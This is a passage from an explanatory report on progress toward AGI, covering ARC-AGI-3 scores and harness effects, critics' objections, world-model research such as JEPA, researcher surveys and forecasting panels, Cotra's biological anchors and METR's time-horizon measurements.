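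The Provider Adapter harness lets a model use such features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's scores at six reasoning-length settings. The scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness. With the adapter, they ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, even with no reasoning. Memory therefore affected the scores far more than longer reasoning did.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of a better model with that of a better memory. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, and that the site's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. Astra is much better than Sol on the same harness, so the headline wrongly suggests that the harness accounts for the whole improvement.

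Which number is fairer depends on the question. People taking the test remember what they were thinking a minute ago, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage. On the other hand, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should manage with only its own notes, and a common harness is the only way to compare companies on equal terms. Outside developers can also write harnesses that do more of the task for the model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own software, but the figure comes from the company itself.

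### Is Astra an AGI?

Astra finished the games, and with the adapter and its longest reasoning it used fewer actions than the typical human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes, it invented a shorthand for the objects in each game, the rules they followed and the moves it planned. ARC Prize describes these notes as compact symbolic world models. This is strong evidence against the view that a language model cannot work out how an unfamiliar environment behaves, although the environments were only flat grids with fixed rules.

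ARC Prize admits that it wrongly predicted before the launch that even an AI able to solve the games would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. The best models tend either not to understand a game at all or to play it about as efficiently as people do.

Nevertheless, ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have a narrow format, deterministic mechanics and definite goals, while real problems often have none of these. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The Next Web reports that OpenAI drew a different conclusion from the score. On OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, however, ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt calls the model the best his organisation has tested and "a meaningful step change".

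The comparison with people also leaves out all the text and practice problems in Astra's training, and counts only the actions it took inside each game. A person brings much less experience to the test. By ARC Prize's measure, Astra learns a new game more efficiently than people do, but Chollet originally also asked how much experience a system needs before it can learn like that.

No test could settle the dispute while people disagree about what AGI means, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that there is no clear way to measure it. The standard in OpenAI's charter is about economically valuable work, so a perfect score on puzzle games is weak evidence that a system meets it. ARC Prize's definition covers any skill a human can acquire, but the games test only a few.

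### Learning after training

Karpathy and Patel object that language models don't learn from one task to the next. A company trains a model, fixes its weights and releases it. The model may then work for a customer for months without getting better at the customer's business, whereas a new employee improves every week.

Patel explained the problem in a 2025 essay by imagining a saxophone teacher whose student leaves after one attempt. The teacher writes down what went wrong and hands the notes to a new student, who also gets one attempt. However good the notes become, nobody learns the saxophone this way. On Patel's podcast that October, Karpathy put AGI about a decade away and made the related argument that a model doesn't remember what a user has told it.

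This objection implies that models will remain poor at any job that has to be learned by doing it. The ARC-AGI-3 results are partial evidence against this. Astra's weights did not change during a game, but it discovered the rules, recorded them and played better as a result. A text record can evidently serve some of the functions that changes in the brain serve when a person learns.

Patel's analogy applies almost exactly to compaction, though, because the model continues from a written summary of what it did before. A summary is enough for a game whose rules fit on a page, but it may not capture the judgement that an editor or a surgeon acquires over years and could not write down. A fair test would compare a model with a new employee in the same job over several months. If written memory were enough, the objection would be much weaker, even if nobody had solved the problem Karpathy and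 Patel describe.

### Where the critics still have evidence

Language models' abilities remain uneven in ways that people's are not. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, yet it scored 7.8% on puzzle games that members of the public could finish. The harness, the software that connects the model to the games, explains part of the gap. With OpenAI's preferred settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, still below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

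*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the puzzles, describes findings that a task's difficulty for people does not correlate with its difficulty for AI. The survey infers that the two reason differently, and that models which fail at easy tasks are relying on surface features. It also said in March 2026 that frontier models consistently do worse than humans on interactive reasoning, but Astra overturned that claim in September. Because of the mismatch in difficulty, an employer who sees a model succeed at something very hard for people still knows little about how it will do at something easy.

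Open-ended research is another weak point, because a program cannot easily check whether an idea is worth pursuing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. There were only two cases, and the main experiments used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have since surpassed. The failure is still informative because it came in the part of the work that required judgement rather than in the parts with a clear standard of success.

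Physical tasks support the critics' case best. A reporter for Transformer qualified for a driving licence in Florida after 50 hours of supervised practice. The system that drives Waymo's robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and can still drive in circles for no apparent reason. This system isn't a language model, and language models cannot drive at all, even though they were trained on a great deal of text about cars. AAAI's panel on embodied AI wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet build a robot with human-level performance across a broad range of tasks, but it saw no intrinsic obstacle to building one.

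It is less clear how much this matters for superintelligence, which concerns cognitive ability. A machine that outperformed every scientist but could not load a dishwasher would still be a superintelligence by most definitions. The physical failures count against language models mainly if LeCun is right that planning and reasoning in general depend on the same understanding that lets a child handle objects.

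### Bets on other designs

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build what he thinks is missing, a world model. Such a system predicts how an environment will change, including as a result of its own actions. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that the company raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before it had a product or a research result of its own.

The company's starting point is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A video generator has to predict every pixel of the next frame, including the flutter of each leaf. A JEPA first converts each frame into a summary list of numbers, called an embedding, and then predicts the embedding of the next frame. The embedding can leave out the leaves and keep the car that is about to turn. A network that gave every frame the same embedding would make perfect predictions but be useless, so the training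 objective includes a second term that forces embeddings to differ.

The results so far are promising on a small scale. According to Transformer, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem by LeCun and two colleagues that gives conditions under which one kind of JEPA recovers the true variables behind its input, such as an object's position. They tested it on a simulated robot arm. When the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is exact. When the data came from goal-directed movements, R² never exceeded 0.5. This is a practical problem because robots doing useful work produce the second kind of data.

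In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun published the most direct comparison with language models, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. They asked whether a text model and an image model trained separately come to represent the world in the same way. To measure this, researchers take about a thousand pictures with matching texts, find each item's ten closest neighbours in both models, and calculate the share of neighbours that the two models have in common. For example, if the text model places "beach" close to "surfer" and "pier", the image model should place the matching pictures close together too.

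The text JEPA learned from pairs of texts that described the same scene in different words. With 109 million parameters, it scored 0.184, or nearly two neighbours in ten, while the best language model in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154. On the same body of text, the JEPA matched next-token prediction with 42 times fewer samples. Balestriero and LeCun argue that a passage and its continuation share an author's style and choice of words as well as a subject, so a language model uses part of its capacity on things that no picture contains.

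This supports LeCun's view that next-token prediction is a wasteful way to learn about the world. But according to the paper, language models also resemble image models more closely as they grow, which weakens the claim that they are a dead end. The experiment measured only this resemblance, and a text JEPA that scores higher on it cannot write an essay or plan a journey. The proof doesn't cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, which are the kind AMI Labs needs. Much of this research is also untested at large scale. The main limitation stated in *SplitJEPA* (2026), another paper from that month, is the small scale of its experiments.

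Other companies are trying different approaches. World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, has raised $1 billion for world models. The head of Odyssey, a rival, told Transformer that world models are roughly at the stage language models had reached with GPT-2. World models need far more data to improve, and first-person video of ordinary tasks is so scarce that start-ups pay people to film themselves doing laundry.

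David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for Ineffable Intelligence. He wants a system that learns entirely from its own experience, as AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game. This is hard to extend beyond games because most of life has no clear winner. Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs, which has $13.5 million, is combining language models with symbolic reasoning because Cao doubts that a network with fixed weights can produce truly new ideas. The company's early example was a strong, flexible and light sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Transformer's staff asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the same thing and thought the resulting design looked passable.

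None of these programmes has yet produced a system as general as the leading language models. This is weak evidence against them, because the designs are only a few years old and neural networks also looked unimpressive for decades. But language models may reach AGI before any alternative is ready. Some people also speculate that a new design is necessary but that AI could invent it.

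## 2012 to 2026: what surveys of researchers and forecasting panels say

Since 2012, several groups have asked AI researchers when they expect machines to match or surpass people. In the longest-running survey, researchers gave even odds of this happening by 2061 in the 2016 edition and by 2042 in the December 2024 edition. They gave dates more than fifty years later when answering another question in the same survey about nearly the same event. Newer panels also include people with a record of accurate forecasting. In 2026, these forecasters and the AI experts both gave dates around 2050.

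### The surveys of researchers

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early survey in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They wrote to participants in conferences on AGI and on the philosophy of AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They asked when a machine would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Of the 100 most cited authors, 29 replied, and their median date for a 50% chance was 2050.

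Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon after that milestone superintelligence would follow, meaning machines that greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. Among the most-cited authors, the medians were 5% and 50%.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, distrusted this sample and polled the Fellows of AAAI, the scientific society, in 2016. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when it would arrive. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. He reported the results in MIT Technology Review under the title *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.

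The two surveys conflict less than that title suggests. Someone who expected human-level machines in 2040 and superintelligence fifteen years later would have ticked "more than 25 years" on Etzioni's form, as would someone who expected superintelligence in the year 3000.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the largest series of surveys. It contacts people who recently published at leading AI venues, using two venues in 2016 and 2022 and six from 2023. Its "high-level machine intelligence" is a harder milestone than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) notes that respondents also assume science continues without major disruption. The latest edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026, and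 an article in the Hungarian business outlet Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the main results.

| Survey | People asked | Replies | Milestone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | conference participants, Greek AI association, most-cited authors | 170 of 549 (31%) | most professions, as well as a typical person | 50% by 2040 |
| Etzioni, 2016 | AAAI Fellows | 80 of 193 (41%) | Bostrom's superintelligence | 7.5% within 25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never |
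| AI Impacts, 2016 | authors at two venues | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | every task / every occupation | 50% by 2061 / about 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | authors at two venues | 738 of about 4,270 (17%) | every task / every occupation | 50% by 2059 / 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | authors at six venues | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | every task / every occupation | 50% by 2047 / 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | authors at six venues | 2,052 of 19,874 (10%), 1,580 analysed | every task / every occupation | 50% by 2042 / 2098 |

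AI Impacts first reported the 2022 date as 2059, but its later papers imply 2060.

The biggest change came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. All three revisions moved the "every task" date earlier. If researchers had been making full use of the evidence, nobody could have predicted the direction of their next revision, so the pattern weakly suggests that they kept underrating the pace of progress. But there have been only three revisions, and the pool of people surveyed changed in 2023, so the pattern is not a sound basis for predicting the next edition's results.

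The 2016 edition also covered what would follow human-level machines. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of such machines, and an 80% chance within thirty. But half of those asked thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had at most a 40% chance of being broadly correct, and only 29% put it above 60%. Like Müller and Bostrom's respondents, those surveyed thought a large change over decades was much more likely than a sudden one.

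### Every task or every occupation

An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. Yet *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey gave a 50% chance of full automation by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. They gave a 10% chance by 2027 for tasks and by 2037 for occupations. In the 2024 edition of the survey, the gap between the 50% dates shrank to 56 years.

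AI Impacts gives most of its questions to random subsets of respondents, so the conflicting dates come largely from different people, few of whom had a chance to notice the conflict. What respondents were thinking about probably influenced their answers. People who got the occupation question considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before naming a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. That draws attention to the jobs that are hardest to automate. The phrase "every task" doesn't bring any particular job to mind, and an AI researcher may picture benchmark tasks. Portfolio reports that the researchers behind the survey don't know why the gap is so large, although they think the different definitions and wordings contribute.

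News reports usually give only the earlier date. AI Impacts conceded in 2022 that its headline figure was biased because it left out the answers about occupations. The surveys don't show which date better represents what researchers believe, and many researchers probably have no settled belief on the question.

Neither milestone is superintelligence. "Every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, so both dates may be too late for cognitive ability alone. But a machine could also be slightly better than human workers at everything without greatly outperforming the best of them.

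### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways, which its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) calls fixed years and fixed probabilities. In the fixed-years format, some respondents give the chance that a milestone will arrive within a set period, such as ten, twenty or fifty years. In the fixed-probabilities format, others give the years by which the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

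Both versions of the question should get consistent answers. A researcher who names 2045 as the year when the chance reaches 50% should also answer "50%" when asked for the chance by 2045. But people asked for probabilities give answers that imply later dates. Grace reported this pattern after the first survey. One possible reason is that asking for the 50% year assumes the chance will reach 50% at some point, while someone asked for the chance within the next twenty years can easily give a small round number.

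Neither wording is clearly better, so AI Impacts uses both and combines the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) separates this calculation into two steps, both of which require judgement: fitting a continuous probability curve to each person's three answers, and then merging the curves.

The choice of curve matters most when every probability a person gives is below 50%. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 30% chance within 50. A symmetrical bell curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 71 years. A lognormal curve, which has a long tail of late dates, passes through the same points and reaches 50% after about 94 years. The researcher never gave a 50% date, so the 23-year difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve.

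Merging forecasts can also move the date. The three invented forecasters, Ada, Ben and Carla, had medians of 2033, 2043 and 2043, so the middle answer is 2043. Averaging their probabilities year by year instead gives a curve that passes 50% in about 2040. In the 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the median respondent expected even odds of automating all labour after 100 years, but the combined curve reached 50% after about 120 years.

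The results still have some use despite these choices. AI Impacts has kept almost all its questions the same since 2016, so the wording can't explain why the forecast dates moved earlier.

### Who answers

Nine out of ten people who received the 2024 invitation did not reply. That matters only if their views differ from those of the people who did. If half of all AI researchers expected high-level machine intelligence before 2040, and that half were twice as likely to reply as the rest, two-thirds of the replies would give a date before 2040 and the survey's median would be too early.

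Grace defends her method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Surveys with more than 20,000 invitations typically get response rates around 10%, and a comparable survey of AI researchers got 4%. Her team pays respondents and sends many reminders. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that strong views about risk would give people no special reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end.

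Grace's team also looked up details of people who had not replied in 2023. Women were about a third less likely to respond than the average person invited. People whose first degree was from Asia were 16% less likely to respond, and those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. A balanced sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Most of Grace's other checks concern the survey's questions about human extinction, so they are less useful for judging the dates.

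Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented too, because their employers publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. If they expect earlier dates than academics do, this also makes the survey's date too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, which would make the date too early. Sending more reminders can't correct for this bias, because it affects who becomes an AI researcher in the first place.

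Even a perfect sample would consist of people skilled at building AI systems, which is a different skill from predicting what the field will achieve in thirty years. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Nobody has received the daily feedback on AGI dates that weather forecasters get on their forecasts. Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates, but she argues that they are still worth having because a government that speeds up or regulates AI is already relying on some guess about the future, usually without stating it.

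### Adding people who are good at forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts and superforecasters the same questions. Superforecasters ranked among the most accurate participants in earlier forecasting tournaments on subjects such as elections and wars. They usually know less about AI than the experts but have more practice at turning evidence into probabilities.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. One question was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance and the experts 45.5%, though only about a dozen experts answered.

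The Forecasting Research Institute began a standing panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in 2025. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists would agree that AGI exists. If this happens, the experts' median year for it was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

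People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition, which is that the event happens this century. The experts gave that only an 80% chance, so their overall chance by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%). The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they multiply the median answers to two questions that different people may have answered differently.

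The panel's definition of AGI is also demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Failure in a single occupation would therefore be enough to delay AGI. A footnote in the institute's report instead defines the milestone as exceeding top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is stricter about skill but allows some exceptions.

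The experts expect AI to have very large effects before it meets that standard. They rated its likely impact by 2040 on the statistician Nate Silver's scale, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average they gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The combined 35% is well above the chance of about 20% they gave that panelists will agree on AGI by 2039. Among people who had answered the same question in the summer of 2025, the expected level rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

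Panelists still disagree widely. In 2025 a quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems, while another quarter gave at most a 30% chance.

### What the panel's questions measure

An early LEAP question shows how easily reporting can change a forecast's meaning. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that each one best matched reality. The average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would choose the rapid scenario, but the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

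*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objects that the share of people who will say something is not the probability that it is true. In an election, for example, a candidate expected to get 45% of the vote may have only a small chance of winning. Likewise, a panelist could be certain that progress will not be rapid and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute accepted the point and changed its report to say that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists" will choose the rapid scenario.

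The 2026 AGI question avoids this mistake because it is about the probability that a majority will agree. But the event is still a vote, so majority agreement will come years after a capable system appears if panelists spend that long arguing about the definition.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) argues that even the panel's slow scenario describes AGI, or something close to it, by 2030. Anyone who expected less had to choose that scenario anyway, and the faster alternatives may have made fast progress seem normal. Calling the slow scenario AGI seems an overstatement, since its factory robots can do only repetitive tasks that need little adaptability. But the paper is right that the survey gave no suitable option to respondents who expected AI to stall.

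### Other definitions, other dates

Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter a forecast and revise it at any time, gives much earlier dates than LEAP. On 26 July 2026, its median forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI" (about 1,800 forecasters) and October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (about 1,900).

The dates may differ mainly because the forecasts are about different events. Metaculus's weaker milestone requires a single system to pass a typed Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a test of ambiguous sentences, and learn an old Atari game. The stronger one requires a longer and more adversarial Turing test, expert-level answers across many subjects, competent programming, and the ability to assemble a model car robotically. A system could do all that without outperforming nine out of ten lawyers, accountants and editors at their jobs. Metaculus forecasters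 could therefore agree with the LEAP panel about how AI will develop and still give a date nearly twenty years earlier.

Some of the site's medians moved later during 2026, even though benchmark scores rose quickly that year. A model may be able to pass every part of such a test long before anyone gives it the whole test. Forecasters have to allow for that delay, so their later dates don't necessarily mean they saw AI slowing down.

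The earliest forecasts came from a small poll in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside its original training. Of these researchers, 22.3% said that AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Only 5.9% said that superintelligence already existed. Just over half thought AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, and the AAAI survey of early 2025 had found similar doubt.

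The 103 respondents chose to take part, so their answers are weak evidence about researchers in general. Still, a fifth of them said AGI had already arrived, a result no poll could have produced in 2016. The LEAP experts, who were asked five months earlier about a stricter standard, expected it to be met decades in the future.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds that all of them have moved their AGI estimates earlier in recent years. It concludes that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, and that none of the forecasts is reliable enough to rule that date in or out.

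### How the forecasts have scored

None of the predicted dates for AGI can be scored yet, but many of the same people have also predicted smaller events. They have mostly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks.

Researchers in the 2016 survey gave even odds that AI would write good high-school essays by 2026. ChatGPT was writing competent short essays by 2023. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to a post by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so this result alone doesn't prove the superforecasters wrong. But the institute presented it as the most surprising of several results that had beaten expectations.

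AI nearly reached one of the LEAP panel's year-end forecasts while the survey was still open. In the spring of 2026, the institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the research group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

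For eight-hour tasks, the experts' median date was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2028. An earlier LEAP report, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, concluded that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

General forecasting skill has evidently not been enough to predict AI benchmark results. The experts' forecasts for the Olympiad were better than the superforecasters', though the experts also thought the result very unlikely. The superforecasters have since revised their forecasts more, and by 2026 they predicted slightly earlier dates than the experts for both AGI and eight-hour tasks.

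### Whether near-term errors discredit the long-term dates

Underestimating benchmark results would suggest that a forecaster's AGI date is also too late, but only if people who are right about benchmarks tend to be right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* offers a partial test of this, because it compares people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted the 2025 results about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

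People can therefore agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about AGI. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, had a median forecast for AGI of about 2031 at the time. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is several decades away. As Epoch AI points out, large benchmark gains may or may not lead to wider effects on society, and a single year of scores is not enough to tell.

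Forecasting errors that run in one direction should still shift later forecasts somewhat. Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to two cases. In the first, benchmarks track useful ability and AGI comes around 2035. In the second, benchmarks run far ahead of useful ability and AGI comes around 2070. If very fast benchmark progress had a 60% chance in the first case and a 40% chance in the second, seeing it should raise the forecaster's probability for the first case from 50% to 60%. That is a much smaller shift toward an early date than headlines about broken records might suggest.

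Forecasters who were surprised by AI's progress on essays, then on Olympiad problems and then on software tasks may be judging each new problem by how hard it is for people. If so, they probably chose their dates for AGI the same way. Forecasters who predicted the scores accurately but doubted that they mattered did not make this mistake.

Predictions about ordinary work are a more direct check on the long-term dates, and some can be checked soon. According to Portfolio, LEAP's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, while the public's median answer is 10%. If the experts' figure also turns out to be far too low, it will be harder to argue that they underestimated AI only on tests.

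## 2020 to August 2026: forecasts by extrapolating trends

Some forecasters measure a trend and extend it to estimate when it will reach the level they think advanced AI requires, instead of asking experts for a date. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, did this with computing power and based the required level on the human brain and on evolution. Since 2025 the research group METR has measured the length of the software tasks AI can complete. The AI Futures Project has used METR's trend and others to predict when AI could replace human programmers. These forecasts depend on whether the trend continues and what level is high enough, and forecasters have had to correct their guesses about both.

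### Biological anchors

Cotra used a four-step method to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, in a 2021 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*. This milestone is defined by AI's effects, so it differs from both AGI and superintelligence.

1. Guess how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020.
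2. Estimate how quickly better algorithms will reduce that amount.
3. Estimate how quickly the compute available for one training run will grow, given the price of chips and what companies will spend.
4. Find the year in which the available compute exceeds the required compute.

Nobody knew the answer to step 1, so Cotra used several "biological anchors". The main ones started from the human brain's computation and differed in the length of the tasks the model had to learn to plan. If a model must work for an hour before anyone can tell whether it did well, each training example takes an hour of computation, so learning long tasks takes far more compute. Another anchor estimated the total calculations done by animal brains over evolutionary history. It counted only nematode worms because all other animals together added a negligible amount, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective,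 *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*.

Cotra's model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. Her own median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. She had lowered her bar for what counts as transformative, thought training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen AI improve faster than she expected.

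The model's largest error was in step 2. Forecasters combine steps 2 and 3 into effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Later data from Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. Suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, which is roughly the distance her model had to cover. At 3.6-fold a year this takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes less than 12. (Her full model gave a later date than this simple sum, partly because it didn't let spending grow so fast forever.)

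Cotra had estimated the gain from algorithms mainly from one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a model that nobody has built. But matching AlexNet was by then an easy task with most of the possible improvements already made, and gains on harder tasks were much faster. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this estimate than on any other major part of her forecasting model.

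When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into an extended version of the model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030. Astral Codex Ten points out that this matches what many people in the field now expect. That agreement is not yet evidence that 2030 is right.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had distrusted the anchors and expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant. By 2026 no new approach had replaced deep learning, and the choice of anchors turned out to matter little. Removing all of them except a human brain that plans over hours to days barely changes the estimates. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist made the better criticism that a seemingly complicated model could depend on one or two guesses, such as the one about algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research added that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such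 quantities instead of ranges. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that forecasters now typically give.

The method also assumes that compute is the limit on AI progress. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* noted that the model's median case required 22 trillion pieces of training data, while one estimate put the available public text at 3.2 trillion tokens. Developers have since found other data, but a forecast based on compute alone would not reveal such a shortage.

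### How METR measures a time horizon

Cotra extrapolated the inputs to AI systems and had to guess what capabilities would result. METR measures what the systems can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that the model completes half the time. METR finds this time horizon in four stages.

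1. It collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. The version of January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is four hours. Where METR has no usable time, it relies on an estimate.
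3. It runs the model on every task several times and records each attempt as a pass or a fail.
4. It fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the curve, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 1/2. Setting p to 80% and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β).

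For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, h is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.6, so the curve predicts success on 98% of one-minute tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 22% of 100-hour tasks. METR can't check the 22% figure because it has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works on them. AI is usually several times faster than people on the tasks it completes. The model's chance of success also varies from one 12-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon METR put at a little over two hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always completed about a third, always failed another third, and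 had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so METR summarises the trend as a doubling time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports a doubling every 196 days over the full series, which starts with GPT-2 in 2019. The doubling time is 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The 89-day figure is sensitive to the choice of tasks, since METR's older task set gave 109 days for the same period. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project later settled on doubling times of about four months and four and a half months, respectively.

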